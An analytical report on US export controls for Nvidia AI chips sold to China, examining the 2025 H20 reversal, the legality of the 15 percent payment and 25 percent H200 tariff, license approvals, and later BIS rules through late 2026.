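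Lutnick told Reuters the day after Nvidia's announcement that the renewed sales were part of a trade deal with China: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." He said on CNBC that US negotiators had told the Chinese they would start selling the chips again, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks*. Bessent called the control a "negotiating chip" that day and said it was "all part of a mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted.

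The timing is consistent with a trade concession to China. The US had just lifted its software controls in exchange for rare earths, and both governments wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to meet later in the year. On June 9, a senior official had said that the US was willing to relax controls on certain chips if China approved rare-earth exports.

However, officials had repeatedly denied that the H20 was among those chips. Hassett told CNBC during the London talks that he did not mean "the very, very high-end Nvidia stuff" (Bloomberg, republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Bessent told senators the same week that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths". On June 12, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee under oath that the administration based its controls on national security and foreign policy, not on gaining leverage in trade talks.

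Krishnamoorthi and Meeks concluded that the administration had misled Congress either in April, about why it imposed the control, or in July. Officials may instead have restricted the H20 for security reasons and only later found that they could trade it for something. That would clear them of misleading anyone in April, but it would not clear Bessent of doing so in June if the H20 had already been part of the negotiations in Geneva and London.

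The officials had a political interest in both sets of statements. In June, Bessent was reassuring senators who worried about a deal, and in July, he and Lutnick had to defend a decision that members of both parties disliked. The decision would be easier to defend as a trade concession, since the US would have received something in return.

China did not act as if it had won a concession. Its foreign ministry responded by repeating its opposition to the politicization of trade. Soon afterward, Beijing told regulators to investigate Nvidia's chips for back doors, as Miller points out in *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*. If McGuire is right that Beijing was holding out for better chips, it might have reacted this way even to one it had requested. But the US and China had already reached their agreement on rare earths in June, and neither Lutnick nor Bessent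 identified anything that China gave up specifically for the H20. The US probably allowed the sales as a goodwill gesture during the truce, and officials later described them as part of the exchange.

### How much did Nvidia's lobbying matter?

The evidence for Huang's personal influence is better. In their letter, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks cite a New York Times report that Trump had decided to lift the restrictions by the end of the hour-long meeting in July. They inferred that Trump had not consulted the departments that normally review export controls. He could have consulted them earlier, but the report fits the rest of the sequence, in which each of Huang's visits came just before a decision in Huang's favor.

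Huang had worked for months to get sales allowed again. He traveled with Trump, testified before Congress and cultivated White House officials who quietly supported global business, according to the opening of the Times article quoted in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. Two analysts told The Wire China that Trump's description of the H20 as "obsolete" closely resembled what Nvidia had been saying in private.

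The company was also aggressive toward its critics. Five people told The Wire China that in private meetings Nvidia's representatives had dismissed supporters of export controls as dumb or uninformed. In March, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a report on chip smuggling, and within an hour Nvidia had asked him for a meeting. Hammond still signed the July letter to Lutnick.

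Lobbying money played a smaller part. Nvidia spent $4.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which takes its figures from Bloomberg. That was seven times as much as in 2024, but less than Microsoft ($9.4 million), Alphabet ($13.1 million), Amazon ($17.9 million) and Meta ($26.3 million) spent. Axios (2025) observed in July that Nvidia was winning in Washington while spending less. The lobbying totals leave out most of what seems to have mattered, such as the chief executive's time and Nvidia's announcement in April that it would build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the US.

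The main change between April and July was in US relations with China. Easing the control in April would have meant conceding something in the middle of a tariff fight, but by July it fitted a truce that Trump wanted to keep. Lobbying alone does not explain why Huang succeeded in July. He had attended the Mar-a-Lago dinner in April, and the government restricted the chip five days later anyway. In May he was already warning that the controls helped Huawei. That month Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, said the administration had "huge respect for Jensen" but that there was still broad concern in both parties about what would happen to chips inside China.

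### Did officials believe that the sales would help the US?

Some officials probably believed the argument for allowing sales. Sacks said the sales could deprive Huawei of business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack" and that Bessent did not want Huawei to have a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's program of building infrastructure abroad. Huang had been making the same argument about dependence, but the officials may have adopted it because they found it convincing.

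Sacks' later conduct suggests he meant it. In December he backed sales of the much faster H200 for the same reason. Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that when Chinese buyers seemed to be turning it down, he said, "They're rejecting our chips", and indicated he was no longer sure the approach would work. He would have had little reason to admit this if the strategy had been only a pretext.

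The belief does not explain the timing. In May, Sacks campaigned against a Biden-era rule on chip exports to the rest of the world, but he also called for aggressive steps to keep advanced chips from being diverted into China. In mid-June, the administration was still citing the H20 control as an achievement. If officials changed their minds about China within a month, they did not say what evidence had persuaded them. More likely, the few who favored sales prevailed once the president agreed with them.

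Rhodium Group says the reversal may be a move from a "freeze-in-place" strategy, which holds China at a fixed level of technology, to a "sliding scale", which lets American companies sell better chips as Chinese ones improve. Lutnick endorsed the second approach when he said the US wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick: Seeking to Get China Developers ‘Addicted’ to US Stack*).

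Moolenaar, a leading opponent of the sales, proposed much the same thing. He wanted a floating limit set slightly above what Chinese chipmakers could produce, so he and Lutnick disagreed less about the principle than about how good Chinese chips were. How good they were depends on the measure used. Huawei's 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,000, so a limit just above that would let Nvidia sell chips far above the 2023 rule's limit of 4,800. A limit slightly above the 910C's memory bandwidth could rule out even the H20. Moolenaar also wanted to count only chips that China could make "at a relevant scale", which would lower the limit but require someone to decide how many chips meet that standard.

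Rhodium Group points out another problem with a sliding scale, which is that it gives Beijing an additional reason to fund its own chipmakers, because the US would let Chinese companies buy better American chips as Chinese chips improve.

### Was it about revenue?

Trump said he had asked for money in return for the licenses. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), he and his allies argued that it is reasonable for the government to benefit when American companies succeed abroad. The deal probably explains why BIS began issuing licenses when it did, on August 8. Press reports summarized by DW say Huang agreed at the White House meeting two days earlier to share the revenue.

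The payment is a poor explanation for the July decision. Nvidia did not mention one when it announced that it would get licenses, and officials talked about magnets and Huawei in the following days. Trump may have raised a payment privately at the first meeting, but nothing in the reporting suggests that he did.

The amounts were also small for the government. If Nvidia had delivered all $16 billion of the H20s that Chinese companies had ordered, 15 percent would have come to $2.4 billion, or about a twentieth of one percent of annual federal revenue. Trump's opening demand would have raised $800 million more. The deal was attractive to Nvidia, even though critics immediately questioned whether the payment was constitutional. The company had already taken a charge for H20s that it could not sell elsewhere, so 85 percent of the price was much better than nothing.

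### Who was left to object inside the government?

Officials had set the 2023 limits very differently. Four former officials told The Wire China that agencies debated the limits for months. The Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies rejected the idea. Commerce lost the argument because the others had the standing and expertise to oppose it.

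By July 2025, much of that opposition had gone. After firing Feith, the White House closed the National Security Council's technology directorate, which had helped design the controls under Biden. BIS had lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export policy and licenses. Three people told The Wire China that the agency had been pushed aside and that Kessler had only limited access to Lutnick. BIS staff did not help draft the May controls on chip design software. A former State Department official said that a few people in the White House and the Commerce Department, particularly Lutnick and Sacks, increasingly decided AI policy. Another former official suggested that technical experts were missing from the process.

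Many of these sources are former officials, some of whom worked on the policies that Trump was undoing, so they had reasons to be critical. The closures and staff losses are easier to verify than the sources' accounts of who had influence, and they help explain how one meeting could settle a question that had previously taken months. But the April control shows that the weakened agencies could still produce a technically careful order.

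An administration official gave a more favorable account, telling The Wire China that "we still controlled a chip that was previously uncontrolled". That is formally correct, but a license requirement limits sales only if BIS is prepared to refuse licenses, and in July the government promised Nvidia approval before reviewing the applications.

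## Was the 15 percent payment lawful, and was it ever collected?

The payment was probably unlawful if the government required it in return for the licenses, but no court appears to have ruled on it. By November 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, so the government's share would have been about $7.5 million. It is unclear whether Nvidia paid it. For the H200, the administration chose a 25 percent import tariff instead, which addresses some of the legal objections but raises a new one.

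### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The Export Clause of the Constitution forbids the federal government to put any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. Two cases in the 1990s show how strictly the Supreme Court applies the clause.

In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled for IBM in a dispute over a tax on insurance for goods the company shipped abroad. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corporation* (1998), the Court described that decision as a categorical bar on any tax on exports. The bar also covers services closely tied to exporting, such as insurance, according to *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service. A general tax that exporters pay along with everyone else is allowed, so Nvidia can owe ordinary income tax on its profits from China.

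In U.S. Shoe, the Court considered whether the government could avoid the ban by charging a fee. Exporters had to pay 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo toward the upkeep of harbors. The Court allows "user fees" for government services, but the charge has to roughly match what the exporter uses. A container of electronics is worth far more than a container of gravel but doesn't make more use of the harbor. The Court therefore ruled that the charge was a tax. The government faced refunds of over a billion dollars, according to FindLaw's *Harbor Maintenance Tax Unconstitutional* (1998).

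The 15 percent payment has the same problem at 120 times the rate. Reviewing a license for $100 million worth of H20s is hardly ten times as much work as reviewing one for $10 million, but the payment would be ten times as large. In the Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said a 15 percent share of sales was about as standard a tax as there is, whatever it's called. He didn't expect the arrangement to last.

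The clause applies only to goods "exported from any State", which weakens this objection. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. If Nvidia shipped the H20s from Asia straight to China, they never left an American state, and the clause might not cover them. US export controls would still cover them, because those controls also apply to foreign-made goods with enough American content.

### The ban on license fees

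The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the chip controls, provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a license application. This is the more direct objection because it applies wherever the chips ship from.

The ban's phrase "in connection with" is broad, and it would be odd for Congress to forbid a small processing fee while allowing a charge that could reach billions of dollars. A defender could still argue that the provision covers only the handling of an application, while the 15 percent was a share of later sales, so Nvidia would have owed nothing if it had received a license and sold no chips. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision that interprets the ban.

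### Was the payment voluntary?

One reply to both objections is that Nvidia agreed to pay, whereas a tax is compulsory. Jensen Huang did negotiate the rate, but Nvidia could not sell the chips in China without licenses, and Trump said he had asked for the payment in return for them.

Nvidia's own disclosures also make the payment look less than voluntary, since companies do not usually list voluntary payments as a legal risk. In August 2025, Nvidia warned investors that any government request for a share of revenue "may subject us to litigation, increase our costs, and harm our competitive position" (quoted in Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*). Nvidia also suggested that it might be able to export without paying if the government never put the policy into law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Raises Concerns Over 15% China Sales Fee Lawsuit*,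 which cites Bloomberg.

Another possible defense is that the payment was a term in a contract separate from the licenses. Jeannette Chu, a former senior policy adviser at BIS, asked whether the deal was part of the licensing process that BIS began with its April letters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). If it was not, the fee ban might not apply. But permission to export is the only thing Nvidia is known to have received in return, which makes the contract hard to separate from the licenses. Thea Kendler, another former official, told the same publication that the legal authority was "murky, even if these are side deals".

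The arrangement's best protection may be that hardly anyone can challenge it in court. A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, which generally means showing a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious plaintiffs, but if either won, the government could deny it export licenses. The exporters who challenged the harbor tax did not face this problem, because they could ship their goods whether they won or lost.

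### What did Nvidia report?

Nvidia's quarterly filings with the US securities regulator are the best public record of what happened to the payment. The table shows what the company reported about its licensed sales to China and the government's share.

| Filing | Licensed sales to China | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, August 2025 | No H20s shipped and no revenue | Officials expect 15 percent of licensed H20 sales, but have published no regulation |
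| Nvidia, November 2025 | About $50 million from H20s | Officials expect "15% or more" of licensed sales, but have published no regulation |
| Nvidia, May 2026 | No revenue from H200s | 25 percent tariff on any H200 that enters the US for inspection |
| Nvidia, August 2026 | Some H200s, worth less than 1 percent of quarterly data center revenue | The same tariff, none of which Nvidia could pass on to customers |

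The 15 percent payment therefore remained an "expectation" for at least three months after Trump announced it. By November, a few weeks before Trump announced the 25 percent charge on the H200, Nvidia was describing the expected payment as "15% or more" and as covering licensed sales of its products in general, not only the H20.

Without a regulation, it was unclear how or when Nvidia should pay, or under what authority. A president needs authority from Congress to levy a tax or duty, and a regulation would normally name the law it relied on. Based on the November filing, the payment at the 15 percent rate would be at most about $7.5 million, compared with the $2.4 billion that the full Chinese order would have brought in. These figures exclude AMD.

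Nvidia reported that in the quarter that ended in July 2025, it sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China that did not face the restrictions. The 15 percent deal did not cover this sale, which was about 13 times as large as the licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported in November.

### How the 25 percent charge works

When Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, he said 25 percent would go to the United States. In January 2026, the administration carried this out with two measures issued a day apart.

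- On January 14, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security.
- On January 15, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review. Its rule requires an independent laboratory in the US to test the chips before they go to China, to confirm that they don't exceed the technical limits.

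A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to travel to the US for testing, and the tariff is due on arrival. The tariff exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products and several other domestic uses. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the tariff would ever apply to a chip that stays in the US.

The testing has a plausible security purpose, but a laboratory in Taiwan could presumably do the same work. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggests another reason for the route. Because most Nvidia chips come from abroad, an import tariff may let the government collect its share without breaking the ban on license fees.

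The tariff also puts more of the risk of a failed sale on Nvidia. Nvidia would have owed the 15 percent only on revenue it had earned, but it owes the tariff when the chips enter the US, before it has delivered them and possibly before it knows whether China will let them in.

### Does the tariff answer the objections?

The tariff gives the charge a stronger legal basis, because a published order now imposes it under Section 232, a law that authorizes duties. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, did not authorize Trump's tariffs, and contrasted it with Section 232, which the Court said does authorize duties.

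The constitutional objection to the tariff is formally weaker, because the Export Clause does not prohibit import tariffs and a chip made in the US and sold to China would not be subject to this one. But earlier cases allow general taxes only if the government does not levy them on goods "in course of exportation" or because of their intended export. An H200 that enters the US only to be re-exported to China fits that description fairly well. The tariff would also be hard to defend as a user fee because it is a percentage of the chip's value, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration does not appear to have made that argument.

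The route through the US may even have strengthened the constitutional case against the charge. An H200 that has been to an American laboratory has to be exported from a US state, while an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan to China arguably never was.

The fee ban also remains a problem because it covers fees "in connection with" a license application. The BIS rule does not mention the 25 percent, and defenders can argue that the tariff comes from a separate law. But the two measures came out together, and the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes them as steps to implement an announcement that included the payment. A court could well conclude that the tariff is, in effect, a license fee.

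The new objection is that the tariff is a strange use of Section 232. The Commerce Department had found that the US depended too much on foreign chips because it made too few of its own. Taxing chips that only pass through the US on their way to China does little to fix that, especially when chips for American data centers are exempt. The Congressional Research Service writes that one could see the arrangement as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the law authorizes.

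Supporters of the tariff can argue that courts have traditionally given presidents a lot of room under tariff laws, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision that reduced judicial deference to federal agencies may limit this. A weaker argument is that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the US, the kind of investment Section 232 is supposed to encourage, but tiny H200 sales give it little reason to move production.

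Unlike the 15 percent share, the tariff has probably brought in some money. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia's H200 shipments to China were worth less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion in data center revenue, or less than $890 million. If customs valued them at about their sale price, the tariff on them came to less than about $220 million. The tariff may not bring in much more soon. In its November forecast for the following quarter, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

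### Lawsuits and Congress

The main known lawsuit is against Nvidia, not the government. In January 2026 two shareholders sued the company in Delaware for records of its agreements to pay the Commerce Department. They alleged unlawful agreements and possible conflicts of interest (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). Their case relies on the fee ban, but because they asked only for records, winning would not end the payments. It could reveal what Nvidia had agreed to and whether it had paid.

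By December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the legality of either charge, and no official audit appears to have been published. The March 2026 Congressional Research Service analysis reaches no verdict on the tariff. It concludes that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may decide in practice whether such arrangements continue.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in early 2026 for a bill that would let Congress block individual chip licenses, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The bill would not settle whether the government may charge for allowing the sales.

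### Should a security license have a price?

Even if the charge were lawful, it would leave a policy problem. The government requires a license because it thinks a sale could endanger national security, and a payment does not make the chip less useful to China's military. Representative Krishnamoorthi told the Associated Press that the government should not be "gambling with our national security to raise revenue". Scissors compared accepting more risk for tax revenue to cutting the defense budget.

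The argument for such a levy is that risk is a matter of degree. If a sale does moderate harm, a levy can compensate the public for some of it, as a pollution tax does, and the government can spend the money on defense or research. Charging 25 percent for the H200 and 15 percent for the much slower H20 looks a little like pricing by risk.

But a pollution tax works mainly by reducing pollution, and these charges were unlikely to reduce chip sales much. The 15 percent payment gave Nvidia little reason to hold back H20s it had already written off. Nvidia could not pass the H200 tariff on to its Chinese customers, so the tariff did not discourage them from buying. At about $12,000 per chip, the government would have received $1,800 per H20, but there is no sign that anyone based the 15 percent rate on an estimate of the harm.

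The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, some former officials worry about trading security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, and point out that the US used to refuse Beijing's attempts to bargain over export controls. Under the tariff, the Treasury forgoes up to a quarter of the value of the chips whenever BIS denies an H200 license.

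## What happened to chip sales to China after the reversal?

Only a small share of the chips that the US cleared for China after July 2025 seem to have reached the mainland, mainly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them and later held up imports. Nvidia earned about $50 million from licensed H20 sales. It then won approval for the much faster H200. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. It has since stopped shipping them.

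### Beijing turns against the H20

On July 31, 2025, just over two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would get its licenses, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. The regulator published no evidence of a flaw. Its notice cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly called Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors.

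Members of Congress had proposed location tracking for chips to catch smugglers. The proposal had not become law, so it does not show that the H20 had tracking, but it made the accusation easier to believe.

In August, Chinese authorities advised companies against using the H20, especially for government work, and asked some of the largest buyers why they didn't choose domestic chips. The Financial Times reported that Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology had offended senior Chinese officials and hardened their position. Nvidia told its suppliers to pause production, and in September the authorities replaced their advice with a ban.

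In late August, Nvidia told investors that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October if the political problems eased. It sold $50 million worth, 1 to 2.5 percent of that amount. At $12,000 per chip, $50 million is about 4,200 H20s, compared with roughly a million in 2024.

### Why the US refused the B30A

Nvidia was already working on a successor for the Chinese market, the B30A. It belonged to Blackwell, the generation after the H20 and H200, and had about half the computing power of Nvidia's B300, according to press reports. In August 2025, Trump said he might allow a slowed-down Blackwell chip, and he later suggested he would discuss Blackwell with Xi Jinping at their October 30 meeting in South Korea.

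The Wall Street Journal reported that nearly all of Trump's senior advisers opposed the sale. They included Lutnick, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who warned of the risk to national security. Trump said after the meeting that Blackwell had not come up. In early November, according to press reports, the White House told federal agencies that it would not allow sales of the B30A to China, and Trump said publicly that the US would keep the most advanced chips for itself.

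Huang wanted this sale too, so his access to the president did not always get him what he asked for. Lutnick had defended the H20 in July, but he was apparently unwilling to go as far as Blackwell.

### Why the US approved the H200

A month later, on December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and AMD the comparable MI325X, in return for a 25 percent charge, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. ArentFox Schiff quotes him as saying the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". These are economic reasons that don't depend on what the chip can do. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), came somewhat closer to a security argument when he said in a BIS press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

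The decision followed intense lobbying by Huang, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. Officials also had a technical argument. Bloomberg reported in December 2025, citing a person familiar with the discussions, that officials considered the security risk limited because Huawei already sold systems with comparable performance. They reportedly expected Huawei to be able to make a few million of its 910C chips in 2026.

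That forecast is very hard to reconcile with the others. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and McGuire projected about half a million 910Cs for 2026. If Huawei could make several million, the H200 would add relatively little to China's supply. The administration published no explanation of why its estimate had risen more than tenfold in six months.

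The H200 is also closer in performance to the B30A than the decisions on the two chips suggest. By Nvidia's specifications, the B30A, as half of a B300, would have performed 2,250 to 2,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, depending on the version. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion, so the B30A would have been only 14 to 26 percent faster at 8 bits. Its memory bandwidth would have been about 4,000 gigabytes per second, a sixth less than the H200's. The B30A's large advantage was in 4-bit arithmetic, for which the H200 has no circuits. That advantage matters more as developers release models with 4-bit parameters, but the refusal to allow its sale seems to have depended at least as much on the Blackwell name, which had come to mean America's best chips.

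### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS carried out the H200 decision on January 15, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that stay below two limits:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000
- a "total DRAM bandwidth" of 6,500 gigabytes per second

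DRAM includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the rule limits memory bandwidth. The table compares four chips with the two limits. The MI325X figures come from AMD's specifications, and the B30A figures assume the chip is half of a B300.

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
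| B30A | about 27,000 to 30,000 | about 4,000 |

The MI325X fits just under both limits, so BIS probably set them to fit products it had already decided to allow. The bandwidth limit is more than four times the 1,400 gigabytes per second that BIS reportedly gave Intel in April 2025.

The April letters required companies to apply for a license, while the new limit only affects how BIS reviews an application. The January rule did not change the tests of speed and density that decide whether a chip needs a license. A company that had received no letter could therefore still design a chip with the H20's computing speed and even faster memory, and sell it to ordinary customers in China without a license.

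To get case-by-case review, an exporter also has to certify several things about the sale:

- It will not delay any American customer's order, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total computing speed of the product's exports to China and Macau will be no more than half of what US customers have received since its launch.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons users, and no such user will get remote access to them.
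- The buyer has procedures for screening its own customers. The exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to users the license does not name, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory in the US will test a sample from every shipment.

The first two conditions respond to an argument the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the 20 signatories had made against the H20, that chips for China take up scarce manufacturing capacity. The condition on foundry capacity will be hard to check because Nvidia would have to show that the TSMC capacity used for an H200 would not otherwise have gone to an American customer's order, and the H200 and Blackwell chips use closely related manufacturing processes. The 50 percent cap is easier to enforce because it relies on shipment records.

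The cap also discourages companies from designing chips specifically for China. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market and did not sell it in the US, so a cap of half its US sales would allow no sales to China. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the US when the rule came out. Both conditions would seem to exclude the H20 from case-by-case review under this policy, although it is far below the performance limits.

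The more lenient review covers only direct exports from the US to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers elsewhere, so it would consider an application to send H200s to Tencent in Shenzhen but would normally deny one to send them to Tencent in Malaysia. Chinese companies could still rent chips in Malaysia from someone else, and the next major rule dealt with such rentals.

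### How many chips did China get?

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released license records obtained from BIS. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) describes requests to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or 26 percent, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

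This would have added a great deal to China's computing power. If all the approved chips were H200s, together they would have 4.4 times the computing speed of the 1.33 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in early 2025, and about 80 percent of the memory bandwidth. They would also have 2.3 times the computing speed of the half a million 910Cs in McGuire's forecast for 2026.

Deliveries were slow to start. Inquisitr reports that on May 11 the records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". On July 14, Kessler told the House committee that very few H200s or equivalents had shipped and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then, the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese buyers.

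Beijing held up the shipments. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licenses arrived in August. Each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, which is lower than the House figure for Tencent and its subsidiaries, and most of it had to stay outside the mainland. Many chips apparently got as far as Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who estimated that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there.

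That number does not fit Nvidia's accounts. Its licensed sales in the quarters that ended in July and October came to less than $3.3 billion. If that had paid for 600,000 H200s, each would have cost less than $5,500, under half the price of an H20. At a more plausible $25,000 each, $3.3 billion would buy about 130,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips in Hong Kong as revenue, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile.

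Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales in the October quarter was 48 times its licensed H20 sales a year earlier, but only about 2 percent of its revenue. If customs used the same value, the 25 percent charge on these sales would be about $600 million. On November 17, Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed chips of this generation to China. Bloomberg reported that Harvey Jones, the board's newly appointed chair, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia may have stopped because of the scrutiny in Washington, but it also had little reason to ship more chips while Beijing was holding back the ones in Hong Kong.

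McGuire had thought Beijing was rejecting the H20 to get better chips. Within four months the United States offered it a better one, the H200, but Beijing held most of those back too. The simpler explanation for its treatment of both chips is that it wanted to limit dependence on American technology, though it could have been waiting for Blackwell. Chinese companies still wanted the H200. They may have inflated their requests because they expected cuts, but 3.4 million chips is far too many for that alone to explain.

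### Did BIS approve too much?

Critics saw the House records as evidence of a careless review. Representative Gregory Meeks said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". McGuire called it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies had received over 30 percent of the chips. The four named buyers account for 31 percent of the approvals, but the records do not show how many chips each received. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application.

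Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, also pointed to two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he suspects are fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. Mast said it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to them, but he did not claim that it had.

Inquisitr also reports the replies. An Nvidia spokesperson said the review had taken more than six months and that approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS said several agencies take part in these decisions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved only about one chip in four, and called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

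Rasgon is right that the amount is tiny for Nvidia, but it can still be large for China, as the comparison with Huawei's output shows. The approval rate is also weak evidence of a strict review, because the 50 percent cap alone may have forced BIS to refuse many of the 3.4 million chips. Under the cap, BIS could have approved all of them only if US customers had already received twice as much computing speed in the same products.

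The critics' argument about the Pentagon list also has a weakness. The Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses, and the January rule excludes military users under a separate definition in the export regulations, so being on the list does not automatically bar a company. The uniform "low" ratings are more worrying, because a review that rates every buyer as low-risk does little to distinguish between them.

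On the day the records came out, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported a more specific allegation. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to speed up approvals of H200 sales. Two of them said that in some cases he had told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc, who had not independently verified the report.

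BIS's statement that several agencies are consulted does not contradict this, since an agency can be consulted and still be overruled. The House records end in May, and the pressure reportedly came in the months before November, so neither the 26 percent approval rate nor Nvidia's "more than half a year" necessarily applies to the licenses in question.

### The November 2026 rule on computing abroad

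Chinese companies could use chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. US officials also suspected some companies abroad, including Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Caputo and Curi (2026) interviewed six high-level sources and report in *Scoop* that Trump approved action against suspected diverters in May, August and November 2026, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time. On November 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Rubio, Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the matter to Trump, who sided with them despite Lutnick's warning that the controls would start a trade war with China. By November 11, the Commerce Department still had not acted. A spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

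Bessent had defended the H20 sales in July 2025 as part of a bargain with Beijing, but he had since turned against selling such chips to China. Lutnick, who had opposed sales of the B30A, had moved toward supporting chip sales.

On November 16, BIS filed an interim final rule that restricts remote access. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). According to the same release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. It is remarkable that the agency responsible for export controls disclaimed authorship of its own rule, and this supports the main point of Caputo and Curi's account, that other departments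 had to overcome resistance at Commerce.

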